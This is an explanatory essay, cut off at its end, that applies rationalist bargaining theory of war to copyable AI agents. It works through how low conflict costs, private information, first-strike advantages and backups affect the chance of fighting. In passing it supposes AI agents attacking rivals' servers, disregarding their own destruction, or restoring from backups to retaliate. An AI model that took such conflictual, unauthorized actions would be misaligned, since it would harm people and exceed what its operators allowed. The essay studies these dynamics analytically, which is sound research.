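# Low conflict costs for copyable AI agents and the range of deals that avoids fighting

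## What is the bargaining range, and why do the costs of fighting set its width?

When two parties want the same thing and either could try to take it by force, there are usually some ways of dividing it that both would prefer to a fight. Political scientists call the set of those divisions the bargaining range. It exists because the two sides can share what a fight would have wasted if they settle instead. The less they would waste by fighting, the narrower the range.

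Some artificial intelligence (AI) agents may be parties of this kind. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little supervision. An agent is copyable if its operators can store its complete state and run it again elsewhere, so destroying one instance need not end the agent. Such an agent could lose less in a fight than a person or a state would, though how much less depends on which costs copying removes. It might also not mind being destroyed, or might fight with cyberattacks that take few resources. If low costs leave less room for deals, would such agents fight more?

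Parts of that argument are in print, but nobody seems to have published all of it. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects conflict to become more frequent and less decisive to the extent that replacing soldiers with machines lowers its cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that handing decisions to AI agents could in some circumstances make conflict faster and larger, but adds that AI could also mediate disputes and monitor agreements. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the standard theory of war to AI and identifies bad information and unreliable promises as the main dangers. Gartzke and Goldstein both build on a 1990s model of bargaining between states, and the argument about copyable agents depends on the same model.

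### From the puzzle of war to the range

War wastes lives, money and often part of the prize, yet wars recur. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that this puzzle isn't solved by the usual explanation, that leaders go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. Suppose two states fight and end up with a border that gives one of them 60% of a province. Had they agreed on that border beforehand, each would have had the same land and kept what it spent on the fighting. This holds however small the costs were, and even if one side gained more from the war than it lost, unless the two enjoy fighting for its own sake. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides did not agree on the likely result in advance.

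To find which agreements are possible, suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. An agreement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p; otherwise B wins it. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. Assume for now that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff, regardless of how widely the payoff might vary.

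A's average payoff from fighting is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A.

A will take any share larger than this and will fight rather than accept a smaller one. The figure p − c_A is A's reservation level, the worst division it would accept rather than fight. B wins with probability 1 − p and pays c_B, so a fight is worth 1 − p − c_B to B. B will accept a division as long as

1 − x ≥ 1 − p − c_B, or, rearranged, x ≤ p + c_B.

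Every division between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore suits both sides better than fighting, and at the two endpoints one of them is indifferent. Subtracting one end from the other gives the width of the range:

W = (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B.

Note that p has dropped out. If A grows stronger, both ends of the range move up by the same amount, and A can expect a better deal, but the room for a deal stays the same. Only the costs change the width. (There is a small exception at the edges. If A has a 10% chance of winning and costs of 0.2, its reservation level comes out at −0.1. Nobody can hold less than nothing, so the range starts at 0 and is a little narrower than the formula gives.)

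### A hundred dollars to divide

Fearon illustrates this with two people, A and B, who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Either of them can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each person, so neither should settle for less than $30. That leaves every split in which A gets between $30 and $70.

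If the fight instead costs each of them $2, fighting is worth $48 to each, and the range runs from $48 to $52. In whole dollars, only three splits ($49, $50 and $51) are strictly better than fighting for both people, compared with 39 when the fight was more expensive.

The case where only one side's costs fall also matters, because many of the disputes people worry about would be between an AI system and humans rather than between two AI systems.

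| Cost of fighting to A | Cost of fighting to B | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Range, in A's share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $30 | $30 | $30 to $70 | $40 |
| $2 | $20 | $48 | $30 | $48 to $70 | $22 |
| $2 | $2 | $48 | $48 | $48 to $52 | $4 |

When only A's fighting costs become low, the range loses about half its width, and B's costs keep the rest open. A gains leverage because the worst deal it would accept improves from $30 to $48. This is one reason why, as Fearon observes, leaders may want a reputation for lower costs than they have. The range nearly closes only when both sides have little to lose from fighting, so the worry about copyable agents applies most strongly when two of them face each other.

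Both the prize and the fight can be non-military. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) lists things that AI agents might bargain over: shares of computing power, legal settlements, payment for AI labor, and the instructions that will govern a jointly trained successor. In DiGiovanni's model, agents that lock in incompatible demands fall back on whatever they had decided to do if bargaining failed, which might be to start a conflict or to leave the resource alone. "Fighting" in the bargaining model can stand for any such fallback that costs both sides something and leaves the prize to chance. Fearon notes the close parallel with lawsuits, where the parties can settle or pay for a trial.

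### Why a narrow range can still be enough

The model predicts that both pairs in the table will avoid fighting if both people know the odds and each other's costs, and A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, a single proposal that B must accept or fight over. In the expensive case, A does best to ask for $70, which leaves B with $30 and just willing to accept. In the cheap case, A does best to ask for $52, because asking for $53 would start a fight worth only $48 to A. A dispute in which fighting cost a cent would also end peacefully, so the model does not support reading the table as a ranking of how likely each pair is to fight.

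Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, give an even simpler rule, which is to give each side a share equal to its chance of winning. A gets p, which is more than the p − c_A it would expect from fighting, and B gets 1 − p, which is more than 1 − p − c_B. At even odds, each side gets $50, whether fighting would cost it $20 or $2. So low costs do not cause war by themselves. They shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, but they also shrink the total loss if the two sides fail to reach a deal, from $40 to $4.

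That result is a benchmark, and it holds when both sides know all the relevant facts, can rely on the deal, and can divide the prize as finely as they like. Relax any of these conditions and a deal can fail:

- Private information: one side knows something about its strength or costs that the other does not, and since it has reason to bluff, the other may demand too much.
- Commitment problems: a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.
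- Indivisible stakes: if the prize comes only in large pieces, perhaps no possible division falls inside the range.

The idea that width matters once one of these problems is present also comes from Fearon. While discussing the advantages of attacking first, he remarks that a smaller range makes war more likely where the issue is hard to divide, and that it may make the problems of private information harder to overcome. He suggests the second point without proving it, and points to related results on trade between a buyer and a seller. The case against low conflict costs depends heavily on whether he was right.

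In some models, higher costs of fighting can make a fight more likely. Baliga and Sjöström analyze a game in which each side can try to seize part of the prize and make itself unable to back down, say by moving troops into disputed land. If only one side succeeds, the other must either give way or fight. If both succeed, they fight. When fighting would cost more, an opponent will give up more to avoid it, which makes trying to seize part of the prize more tempting.

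Suppose two equally strong, risk-neutral sides each hold half of a prize worth 1. Each can try to grab a larger share, which costs 0.04 and succeeds half the time. If war costs each side 0.2, a successful grab raises a side's share from 0.5 to 0.7. Trying is then worthwhile whatever the other side does, so both try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and go to war. If war costs each side 0.02, a successful grab raises the share only to 0.52, so neither side tries and there is no war.

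Slantchev, in a model of war as costly bargaining, finds another way that fully informed sides can end up fighting. Each side can hurt the other and endure being hurt, and each fears that stopping too soon will lead to a settlement that is especially bad for it. This fear can keep both in a fight that benefits neither. The mechanism depends partly on a wide range of acceptable settlements, because some must be much worse for one side than others. These models don't refute the worry about low costs of fighting, but they do mean that the width of the range isn't enough to judge the risk of war.

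### Low costs compared with what?

The costs in the model are fractions, with c_A equal to what A loses by fighting divided by what A has at stake. If the prize in the example rises from $100 to $1,000 and the damage stays at $20 each, each side's cost falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The range then narrows from 30%–70% of the prize to 48%–52%, the same range as when fighting over $100 cost each side $2.

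The range is still $40 wide, but its share of the prize matters when one side misjudges the odds. The spread of uncertainty, ε, is how far the true p may lie above or below the uninformed side's best estimate. An error of five percentage points is worth $5 when the prize is $100, which fits inside the $40 range. When the prize is $1,000, the same error is worth $50, which exceeds the range.

Fearon points out that two states with little to gain by beating each other have high costs relative to the stakes, even if a war would do hardly any damage. The two sides may also have different amounts at stake. If the prize is worth $100 to A and $1,000 to B, then $20 of damage is a cost of 0.2 for A and 0.02 for B, so B will concede much less than A beyond a split that matches their odds of winning.

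The cost of restoring an agent matters relative to the value of what is in dispute, so an agent that is cheap to restore is not necessarily a low-cost fighter. If restoring it takes $50 of computing time, that cost is large in a quarrel over $100 but almost nothing in a quarrel over a data center, though fighting may have other costs.

Fighting also does some damage to the prize. Goldstein uses a version of the model in which a fight destroys a fixed fraction of the disputed resources. If the odds are even and the fight destroys 20%, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. The range then runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and its width equals the fraction destroyed. An agent that is indifferent to its own destruction would still suffer this loss, because the fight destroys part of what it is fighting for.

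### What aversion to risk adds

The arithmetic so far has assumed that both sides are risk-neutral. Most people are risk-averse about large stakes and would rather have half for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing. Because a fight is a gamble, risk-averse sides have a reason to avoid it even when it costs nothing. Fearon notes that a range of deals both sides prefer to fighting still exists in that case.

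One can see how wide it is by giving each side a square-root utility, so that a share x is worth √x to whoever holds it. A quarter of the prize is then worth half as much as the whole. With even odds and no costs, a fight is worth

0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

to each side. A is indifferent between fighting and a share of 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5. B is in the same position, so A can have at most 0.75. The range runs from 0.25 to 0.75, half the prize, with no costs of fighting anywhere in the sum. On $100 that is $25 to $75, wider than the range that a $20 fight gave two risk-neutral people.

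Costs still matter, but less. If fighting costs each side 0.2 in units of utility, the range runs from 0.09 to 0.91. If the cost falls to 0.02, the range runs from about 0.23 to 0.77. This tenfold fall in costs narrows the range from 0.82 to 0.54, whereas for risk-neutral sides it would narrow from 0.40 to 0.04. The claim that agents with low fighting costs have almost no room for a deal therefore applies mostly to agents that are close to risk-neutral.

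It is an open question whether AI agents would be risk-neutral or risk-averse. Fearon thinks state leaders plausibly dislike gambling on war, since they normally want to keep their territory and power, and he compares a leader who seeks out such gambles to a compulsive gambler. That reasoning may not apply to AI agents, whose attitude to risk depends on their training. There is also reason to expect copyable agents to be closer to risk-neutral than people are. If an agent's copies are in hundreds of separate disputes and the agent cares about the total outcome, wins and losses will tend to average out, so it can judge each dispute by its expected value.

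An agent that liked risk would be harder to bargain with. Suppose a share x of the prize is worth x² to each side. A costless fight at even odds is again worth 0.5, but neither side will accept less than about 71% of the prize, and no division gives both that much. A bargaining range reappears only when fighting costs each side at least 0.25. Low costs would therefore be enough to rule out a deal between two such agents, even if both had complete information and could divide the prize as finely as they liked.

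## When does a narrow range make a misjudgment more likely to end in fighting?

Two sides can reach a deal within a range only a few dollars wide if both can see where it lies. Usually they have to estimate the odds, and they may be wrong. The risk of fighting then depends on how wide the range is compared with how unsure the sides are. Low costs narrow the range, so they raise the risk mainly when the uncertainty does not shrink along with them. Fearon suspected that wider ranges allow for more error, but a $40 range is safer than a $4 range only in some cases.

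### Two sides that guess wrong

Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let p_B be B's estimate of A's chance. A will refuse any share below p_A − c_A, and B will refuse to let A have more than p_B + c_B. The two can see a deal only if

p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B = W.

The left-hand side measures their combined optimism. If A gives itself a 60% chance of winning and B gives itself 55%, the two chances add up to 115%, an excess of 0.15. Costs of 0.2 each would cover that excess, but costs of 0.05 each would not.

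Fearon gives the extreme case in which both sides are certain they would win. In the $100 dispute, if a fight would cost each person $20, each would then expect $80 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that most wars begin with disagreements about relative strength.

When errors are smaller, whether a deal remains possible depends on the width of the range, W. Suppose each side's estimate misses the true p by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that each is within five percentage points of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the difference p_A − p_B has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. The chance that this difference exceeds W, leaving no deal that both sides would accept, is practically zero when W = 0.4, about 8% when W = 0.1, and about 29% when W = 0.04.

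These percentages follow from the assumed errors and are not estimates of how often anyone fights. They do show that the risk depends on the size of the errors as well as the width of the range. If the standard deviation of the errors falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the risk at W = 0.04 drops from 29% to 8%, the same as for a range of 0.1 with the larger errors. Even if fighting had no costs, errors of this kind would hide the deal only half the time. The other half of the time, they make the two sides too pessimistic on balance, so the range looks wider than it is.

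### Should rational sides correct for each other's estimates?

The calculation assumes that each side trusts its own estimate, but a careful agent might revise it. B's willingness to fight is evidence that B knows something A doesn't, so A should lower its own estimate.

This objection has a long history in game theory. Fearon uses John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs, so they can disagree about the odds only if their information differs. He also cites Robert Aumann's result that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that it cannot be common knowledge between them that both are rational and that their estimates differ.

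*Mutual Optimism and War*, a 2007 paper by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, applies this reasoning to the decision to fight. It begins with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might reason that a 4 is better than average and agree to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will agree only if he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. Bob should do the same, but then a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s would tie and both players would lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

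Their theorem extends the example to war. They assume that war happens only if both sides choose to stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement instead. Under those conditions, war never happens in equilibrium, whatever private information the two sides have. The proof is short. Take all the situations in which they would go to war. Across those situations, A's average chance of winning must be at least as large as its average share from a settlement plus its cost of fighting, or A would settle. The same goes for B. Now add the two conditions together. The chances of winning sum to 1 and so do the settlement shares, which gives

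1 ≥ 1 + (average cost to A) + (average cost to B).

That is impossible if fighting costs anything. The result is the same whether the costs are 0.2 or 0.0002, so a narrow range would be no more dangerous than a wide one for agents that reason this well, in disputes that fit the assumptions. Fey and Ramsay find that the result also holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as a tendency to ignore bad news.

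Human leaders may not reason this way, though AI agents might. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their chance of winning because the other side refused to back down, but they often revised their view of how willing that side was to fight.

The larger problem with Fey and Ramsay's model is its assumption that either side can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar point out in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this allows one side to impose a settlement on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose the odds are even and fighting costs each side 0.25, so a war is worth 0.25 to each. If the proposed settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, the side with 0.2 would do better by fighting, and no private information is involved. Yet in the model it ends up with 0.2, because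 its opponent can always choose to negotiate.

Slantchev and Tarar think the mistake comes from treating war like trade. People can decline a trade they don't like and keep what they have, but to prevent a war they have to offer the other side enough that it won't fight. Behavior is also less informative in a crisis. A trader who agrees to a deal reveals that they expect to profit, whereas a state that stands firm may be strong, or may be weak and hoping for better terms.

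Fey and Ramsay defended their assumptions as a way to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and they agreed that war can happen in models where one side can start it alone. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they argue that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war in those models. Slantchev and Tarar define optimism differently and find that it is both necessary and sufficient in their own model, so much of the disagreement is about the definition. For copyable agents, the important question is whether one can attack without the other's consent, and an agent that can break into its rival's servers presumably can. Reasoning well about the other side's estimate therefore changes the source of the danger but doesn't remove it, because rational agents may deliberately risk war.

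### A gamble that a careful agent would take

In Fearon's account, this risk arises when a side has to decide how much to demand without knowing how much its opponent will concede. A larger demand gains more if the opponent gives way, but makes the opponent more likely to fight.

To see how the width of the range affects that choice, suppose B knows p, but A knows only that p lies between m − ε and m + ε, where m is A's best estimate and every value in between is equally likely. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share x. Fey and Ramsay discuss a model of this kind that Reed published in 2003. The chance of fighting follows from a few lines of algebra.

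B accepts if x ≤ p + c_B, so the lowest value of p at which B accepts is t = x − c_B. If p is below t, B is too strong to accept such a large demand, and it fights.

Now suppose A raises its demand by a small amount d. It gains d whenever B still accepts, which happens with probability (m + ε − t)/(2ε). But B will now fight in a few cases where it would have accepted before, and those cases have probability d/(2ε). In each of them, A gives up a settlement worth t + c_B for a fight worth t − c_A, a loss of

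(t + c_B) − (t − c_A) = c_A + c_B = W.

The raise is worthwhile as long as m + ε − t is greater than W. A therefore stops at t = m + ε − W. B fights if p is anywhere from m − ε up to that point, a stretch of length 2ε − W out of a total of 2ε. So

probability of fighting = 1 − W/(2ε).

If W is at least 2ε, A does best by making a demand that even the strongest possible B would accept, so the probability of fighting is zero.

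The formula gives the following results when A's best estimate of its chance of winning is 50% and ε = 0.1, so that its true chance could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

| Cost of fighting to each side | Width W | A's best demand | B fights if p is below | Chance of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | never fights | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 80% |

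A's demand does not fall steadily as conflict costs fall. When these costs are high, A can safely demand 0.60, because even a strong B would accept that to avoid a fight. When they are low, B would give up very little to avoid a fight, but A also has little to lose if B refuses. A could guarantee peace by demanding only 0.42, but demanding 0.58 gets it about 0.48 on average, even though this leads to a fight four times out of five.

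A has made no mistake here. Its best estimate is correct on average, it knows how unsure it is, and it understands that B will fight if the demand is too high. (The total harm is a separate matter, since each of these fights also wastes less.)

The risk of fighting depends on W and ε only through their ratio. If A could narrow its uncertainty from ±0.1 to ±0.02, even a range of 0.04 would be wide enough to prevent fighting. If its uncertainty were ±0.2, a range of 0.1 would leave a 75% chance of a fight. Low conflict costs therefore don't lead to fighting if the agents can measure each other's strength precisely enough. Whether copyable agents could do that is a separate question.

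The chance of fighting also depends on whether costs fall for one side or both. If fighting costs A only 0.02 but still costs B 0.2, the range is 0.22 wide, which is just enough to prevent fighting when ε = 0.1. When ε = 0.2, the chance of fighting is 45%, compared with 90% if both sides have costs of 0.02.

The result doesn't depend on the assumption that every value of p is equally likely. Slantchev and Tarar analyze a case with only two possibilities, in which the opponent is either weak or strong. The uninformed side can make a generous offer that both would accept, or a low offer that only a weak opponent would accept. It does best to make the low offer if the probability that the opponent is strong is below

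(gap in p) / (gap in p + W),

where the gap in p is the difference between a strong opponent's chance of winning and a weak one's. Suppose the gap is 0.1. With W = 0.4, the uninformed side will risk a fight only if it thinks the opponent is at most 20% likely to be strong. With W = 0.04, it will take the same risk even if the opponent is 71% likely to be strong.

Fearon allows B to tell A how strong it is before A makes its demand. But if some announcement led A to ask for less, every B would make it, weak or strong, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves, for the case of uncertain costs, that such talk does not change the risk of war as long as A doesn't choose its demands at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had predicted three days earlier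 that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and the warning did little to change German minds.

A side may also have military reasons to keep its strength secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that this disagreement was a major cause of the war, because it led Russia to refuse to make serious concessions. Japan could not just announce that its army was good, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim.

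### Uncertainty about costs behaves differently

Suppose now that both sides know p, but A doesn't know how much a fight would cost B. This could easily happen with copyable agents, because A might know how strong B is without knowing whether B has a working backup.

Let B's cost be anywhere from 0 to C, with every value equally likely. A demands a share p + y, where y is what it asks for beyond a split that matches the odds. B fights if its cost is less than y, which has probability y/C. A's average payoff is

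(1 − y/C)(p + y) + (y/C)(p − c_A).

This is largest when y = (C − c_A)/2. The chance of fighting is then y/C, or

½ × (1 − c_A/C),

and it is zero if c_A is larger than C. This is a special case of a general result in Fearon's appendix.

| Cost to A | Highest possible cost to B | Chance of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 47.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0% |

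Between the top two rows, all the costs fall by a factor of ten and the risk of fighting doesn't change. A's demand shrinks in the same proportion, because when B's cost can be at most 0.04, A can't be wrong about it by more than 0.04. Low costs limit uncertainty about the costs themselves, but they don't limit uncertainty about strength in the same way.

If A makes the demands and only A's cost of fighting falls, the risk of fighting rises. A then has less to lose from a refusal, while B might still have a lot to lose, so A is tempted to make a large demand. If only B's cost falls, the risk goes down. So when only one side becomes copyable, the effect depends on whether that side makes the demands.

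Proportional shrinkage is a special case. Suppose instead that B's cost is at least L and could be up to D higher. The same steps give a chance of fighting of ½ × (1 − (L + c_A)/D), or zero if L + c_A is greater than D. Here L + c_A is the narrowest the bargaining range could be, and D is how unsure A is, so the risk again depends on the ratio of width to uncertainty. If easy restoration lowers the costs that everyone knows about but leaves A as uncertain as before, the risk goes up.

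Suppose a fight costs B 0.02 if it has a backup and 0.2 if it doesn't. A can ask for p + 0.02, which B will accept either way, or gamble on p + 0.2, which B will accept only without a backup. If fighting costs A 0.2, the gamble is worth taking when A thinks B is less than 45% likely to have a backup. If fighting costs A only 0.02, the gamble is worth taking when A thinks that likelihood is below 82%. Two agents that both have backups but can't prove it to each other could therefore get into fights that neither would have risked if each had known about the other's backup.

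*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) establishes a more general link between low costs and fighting. When costs are private and the odds are known, a side with lower costs is at least as likely to end up at war as the same side would be with higher costs, and its expected payoff is at least as high. This holds however the two sides bargain. The theorem compares a low-cost and a high-cost version of one side when the opponent can't tell which it faces. It doesn't cover a general fall in costs that everyone knows about, and the top two rows of the table show that such a fall can leave the risk unchanged.

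### Could a better way of bargaining prevent the fights?

All of these numbers come from a procedure in which A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight. That gives A a strong reason to risk a demand that B might reject. Agents might instead exchange offers for weeks or use a mediator, so these numbers alone don't show which risks would remain under any procedure.

Fey and Ramsay answer this with a tool from economics called the revelation principle. If two sides can reach an outcome through some procedure, however complicated, they can also reach it through a simple one in which each privately reports what it knows and has no reason to lie. So proving that no simple procedure of this kind can achieve an outcome proves that no procedure can. They also require agreements to be voluntary. Either side can attack instead of accepting a proposal, and it can take into account what the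 proposal reveals about its opponent.

An outcome is always peaceful if no combination of strengths and costs leads to war. When only costs are uncertain, an arbitrator can achieve this by proposing the split from Baliga and Sjöström's rule, which gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Both sides prefer this split to fighting, whatever their costs, and neither has a reason to bluff because nothing they say will change the proposal.

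Fey and Ramsay show that if costs could be as low as zero, every procedure that always avoids war, including arbitration, must give each side an average share equal to its chance of winning. If a procedure gave better terms to sides with low costs, a side with high costs would pretend to have low costs, since the pretense carries no risk when nobody ever fights. The better terms would then go to everyone. A procedure can therefore give better terms to sides with low costs only if it sometimes ends in war.

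A side that can make demands gives up the profit from gambling if it settles for a split at the odds, but that profit is small when fighting costs are low. In the top row of the table, A's best demand earns it 0.025 more on average than a split at the odds, or $2.50 out of $100. In the second row, where all costs are a tenth as large, it earns only 25 cents more. If two sides with low fighting costs are unsure only about each other's costs, splitting at the odds is a simple way to avoid war, and they have little reason to reject it.

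Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. As before, an always-peaceful procedure must offer the same average terms to strong and weak versions of a side, or the weak would imitate the strong. But now the terms have to satisfy the strongest version of each side at once, and both may expect to do well in a fight. This is possible only if the combined costs of fighting reach a threshold: the average chance of winning that the strongest possible A would expect, plus the average chance that the strongest possible B would expect, minus 1. If the costs are lower, the minimum shares of the two strongest versions add up to more than the whole prize, and no procedure is always peaceful. If the costs reach the threshold, a fixed split is enough to avoid fighting.

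In the example where only B knows p, A has no private information and expects to win with probability m. The strongest possible B knows that p is m − ε, so it expects to win with probability 1 − m + ε. The threshold is

m + (1 − m + ε) − 1 = ε.

A take-it-or-leave-it demand, by contrast, is sure to avoid fighting only if the width W is at least 2ε. When W is between ε and 2ε, a better bargaining procedure would prevent the fighting that such a demand can cause.

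At W = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the range is just wide enough for a fixed split to prevent fighting. The split must give A exactly 0.45, because a fight is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to A, and the strongest possible B will concede at most 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. The same pair had a 50% chance of fighting when A made the demand. But A would have to agree to the fixed split, and its best demand earns it more, 0.475 on average, so the stronger bargainer may not want to use a procedure that would always avoid fighting.

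At W = 0.04, no fixed split is possible, because A will not take less than 0.48 and the strongest B will not let A have more than 0.42. Bargaining cannot close that gap, though an outsider could by adding to the prize.

A mediator can still reduce the risk. If the mediator proposes to give A 0.54, B accepts when p is at least 0.52, which happens 40% of the time. B's acceptance tells A that p is between 0.52 and 0.60, so a fight would be worth 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.54 to A on average, and A has no reason to refuse the deal. The two fight 60% of the time instead of 80%. The same reasoning gives a chance of fighting of 1 − W/ε whenever W is below ε. A more elaborate procedure might do better, but none could bring the chance to zero.

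| Width W (with ε = 0.1) | A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand | A mediator proposes the best fixed split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 80% |

The example makes peace easier to guarantee by giving only B private information. Suppose instead that each side knows something about its own strength that could move p by up to 0.1 in its favor or against it, with an average effect of zero. The strongest possible A then expects to win 60% of the time, and so does the strongest possible B, so the threshold for their combined costs doubles to 0.2. Two AI agents with undisclosed capabilities would be in this position, and costs of 0.05 each would no longer be enough for any procedure to guarantee peace.

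### Waiting instead of fighting

In the take-it-or-leave-it model, war follows automatically if B refuses. This is a strange assumption, because a side that dislikes an offer can usually make a counteroffer. Leventoğlu and Tarar's 2008 paper, *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, examines what happens when B can make one.

Robert Powell had already studied a model in which the two sides take turns making offers, and a side that received too low an offer still went to war immediately. Leventoğlu and Tarar attribute this to when each side could attack. In Powell's model, a side could attack only in rounds when its opponent made the offer, so a dissatisfied side had no threat to back up its own proposals and could gain nothing by making one. Leventoğlu and Tarar let both sides attack in any round. A dissatisfied side can then expect a good deal from its counteroffer,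 and if it is patient enough, it will wait for that deal instead of fighting. Peaceful outcomes become possible even when the first offer is too low, and in some of them the two sides agree only in the second round.

How patient does it have to be? Say that A currently holds 10% of the prize, the odds in a fight are even, and a fight would cost each side at least 0.2. A can attack now and expect at most 0.3. Or it can live with 0.1 for one more round and then get up to 0.7, the most B would concede. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, peaceful outcomes exist if A values a payoff in the next round at no less than

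(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.33

times the same payoff now. If the lowest possible costs are 0.02, A can expect up to 0.48 from attacking and at most 0.52 from waiting. The requirement becomes (0.48 − 0.1)/(0.52 − 0.1), or about 0.90. A narrow range makes waiting less attractive, because there is less to wait for.

Software agents might still meet the stricter requirement easily. Leventoğlu and Tarar note that the sides discount the next round less when less time passes between offers. Agents that exchange offers in seconds would hardly discount it at all. They would have more reason to hurry if the opponent could use the time between offers to build up its forces.

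Patience doesn't guarantee peace even in this model. At the same level of patience, A may instead make no counteroffer and go to war if its costs are low. Leventoğlu and Tarar find this outcome less plausible when A is very patient, because it requires a low-cost A to expect no gain at all from further bargaining. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what the two sides expect of each other.

Their model also covers only uncertainty about costs. When the sides are unsure about strength, more rounds of talks can't eliminate the risk of fighting, because Fey and Ramsay's impossibility result applies to procedures of any length. With ε = 0.1 and one informed side, two agents whose range of deals is narrower than 0.1 will sometimes fight, however patient they are.

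## Do low costs also make broken promises and indivisible stakes more dangerous?

Two sides that agree exactly on the odds of winning and on each other's costs may still fight if they can't trust each other's promises or can't divide the prize finely enough. Low costs of fighting can make both problems worse, though in one important case the costs hardly matter.

### The advantage of striking first

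Fearon illustrates the problem of broken promises with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Both would gain from agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the agreement.

To put this in the bargaining model, let p_f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. A deal now has to be good enough that neither side would do better by launching a surprise attack. A needs at least p_f − c_A, and B will let A have at most p_s + c_B. A lasting division exists only if

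p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B = W.

Suppose the odds are even and striking first adds five percentage points to a side's chance of winning. Then p_f is 0.55, p_s is 0.45 and the gap is 0.1. If fighting costs each side 0.2, any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65 will hold. If it costs each side 0.02, A needs at least 0.53 but B will concede at most 0.47, so no share will hold.

In the low-cost case, both sides would still prefer an even split to open fighting, which would leave each with 0.48. But either side could expect 0.53 by attacking while the other kept the peace, leaving its victim with 0.43. As Fearon stresses, deals that both sides prefer to fighting still exist, but nobody can enforce them.

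Low attack costs alone don't create this problem. Fearon considers the case where attacking costs less than defending but doesn't improve the attacker's odds of winning. The range of lasting deals narrows, because each side compares a deal with a low-cost attack, but some range remains as long as attacking costs anything. An agent that can attack a rival's servers for almost nothing is therefore in the gunslingers' position only if surprise also improves its odds.

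Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by eliminating every deal. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then, and the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages more often aggravate other causes of war, such as private information. For example, if ε = 0.1 and only B knows p, a first-strike gap of 0.1 doubles the width needed for a fixed split to prevent fighting, from 0.1 to 0.2.

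Fear of the other side can have the same effect. In one of the models that Baliga and Sjöström survey, each side knows its own cost of launching an attack but not its rival's. Suppose each side holds half the prize, and striking first gives a 60% chance of winning the whole. War costs each side 0.09, and a side that chooses to attack pays an extra cost of between 0 and 0.095. Attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.51 before the extra cost, compared with 0.5 for staying at peace, so only the roughly one side in ten with an extra cost below 0.01 would do it. The rest want peace, but they would rather attack than be attacked. Since any rival might be one of the aggressive ones, sides with slightly higher costs attack too, which makes attacks more likely and leads sides with even higher costs to join them, until everyone attacks. If war cost each side 0.11 instead of 0.09, nobody would attack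 a rival they expected to be peaceful, so peace would at least be possible.

Backups might reduce the advantage of striking first as well as the cost of fighting. Fearon notes that the gunslingers can't protect themselves by threatening to retaliate later, because a successful ambush kills the victim. A copyable agent might come back from a backup and retaliate. If its rival expects that, a surprise attack gains less, and p_f − p_s shrinks. Whether backups make preemptive attacks more likely therefore depends on which they reduce more, this gap or W.

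### Power that is about to shift

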